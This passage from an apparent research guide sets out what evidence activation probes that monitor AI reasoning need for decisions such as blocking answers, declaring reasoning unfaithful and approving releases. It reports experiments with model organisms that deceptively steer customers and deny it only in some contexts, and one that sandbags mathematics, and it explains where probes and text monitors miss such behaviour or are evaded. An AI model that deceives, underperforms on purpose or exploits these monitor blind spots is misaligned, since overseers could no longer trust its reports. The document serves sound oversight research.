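| Send a trace to review | Recall and share of correct flags on recent traffic, and an advantage over a monitor that reads the text | Results for how well probes predict; judgement for how many false flags are acceptable |
| Stop reasoning early | Accuracy with and without stopping, on the same kind of question | Results |
| Block an answer | False-alarm rate on ordinary traffic and on harmless lookalikes, and a second check of flagged answers | Results for false alarms and second checks; judgement for the acceptable rate |
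| Declare a piece of reasoning unfaithful | Repeated runs of the question with and without the suspected influence; also removal or swaps, if the claim is about an internal signal | Results for how single runs mislead; judgement that these tests are enough |
| Take silence as assurance | Recall on planted cases of every relevant kind, including kinds absent from the probe's training, and evidence that the behaviour depends on the signal | Results for how silence misleads; judgement for what would make it safe |
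| Approve a release | The evidence for silence, plus tests of behaviour, monitoring of the text, and attempts to evade the probe | Judgement |

Review, early stopping and blocking don't require evidence that the model uses the decoded information. Stopping is itself an intervention, and its effect on accuracy is easy to measure. Researchers have shown that early stopping can save many tokens with little loss of accuracy.

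Blocking needs stricter evidence than review because no human corrects the probe's mistakes. Blocking also gives users a reason to search for wording that avoids the probe. Google's new probe designs didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them, so good performance on ordinary traffic is weak evidence that a probe will stop a determined user.

#### Declaring reasoning unfaithful

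This decision rests on a claim about what produced a particular answer, and a flag that is right 15% of the time can't support that claim. A better probe would help, but its output would still be a prediction based on other cases. Rerunning the question with and without the suspected influence tests the case itself. The reruns give only a probability that the influence changed any one answer, so the overseer should report that probability.

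Gupta and colleagues distinguish claims about a model's behaviour, the practical effects of that behaviour, and its internal causes, and argue that each needs its own kind of support. "The hint changed the answer" is a claim about behaviour, which can be tested by changing the input. "The model decided to follow the hint and hid this" is a claim about internal causes. Supporting it requires removing or swapping the decoded signal, checking that any removal is complete and selective, and showing that the signal is labelled correctly.

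#### Taking silence as assurance

A probe's failure to flag a behaviour is reassuring only if the probe rarely misses that behaviour when it occurs. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free version. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials when the system prompt identified a business customer, but only 2% of the same denials when the prompt identified a free user.

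The researchers suggest that, in its free-user role, the model may in a sense believe that it has no hidden goal, so the probe may have been right not to flag the denial. But an auditor who asked only as a free user would have received no warning and approved a model that deceives its business customers.

Context also mattered for another model, which deliberately underperformed in mathematics. The probe separated its false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63, but this rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the underperformance.

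Causal evidence is useful here because it bears on cases that weren't planted as tests. If removing a signal stops the behaviour in many different settings, the behaviour is less likely to occur without that signal. But the model may have another way to produce the behaviour that the tests didn't activate. When missing the behaviour would be serious, a probe's failure to detect the signal therefore shouldn't be the only assurance that the behaviour is absent.

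#### Approving a release

A release exposes the model to users, tasks and conversation lengths that the tests didn't include, and if the developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw it. The probe's results can support approval, but only as one of several sources of evidence, preferably with different weaknesses. For example, a text monitor can miss what the model doesn't write down, while a probe can miss a signal that has moved within the model's activations. If both rely on the reasoning naming the hint, they will both fail when it doesn't, so their agreement adds little evidence.

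### When to retest

A probe's results apply to a particular model, under particular conditions. Several kinds of change call for new tests:

- **A new version of the model.** Thresholds may not carry over. In the answer-key test, the same method of setting them produced false-alarm rates from 0% to 97%, depending on the model and the probe.
- **New training.** *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study, found that better pretraining improves models' ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' output can also make them better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. A probe that partly relies on the text could lose accuracy as a result. Training against the probe calls for a retest most urgently.
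- **Different inputs.** Google's researchers found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Even a change in the template that formats conversations can matter, because some templates delete earlier reasoning before the probe runs.
- **Different users.** If unfaithful traces become ten times rarer, the share of correct flags in the earlier example falls from 15% to under 2%, although neither the probe nor the model has changed.

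The retest needs enough unfaithful traces to estimate the probe's recall precisely. If the probe catches 90 out of 100, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. Planted hints can supply these traces, but some of the hints should be of new kinds. Otherwise the test will show only whether the probe still detects the old kinds.

After any substantial training, measuring recall and false alarms again is enough if the signal is used only for review or blocking. If a decision relies on evidence that the model uses the signal, researchers also have to repeat the interventions, because the new weights may produce the same behaviour in a different way.
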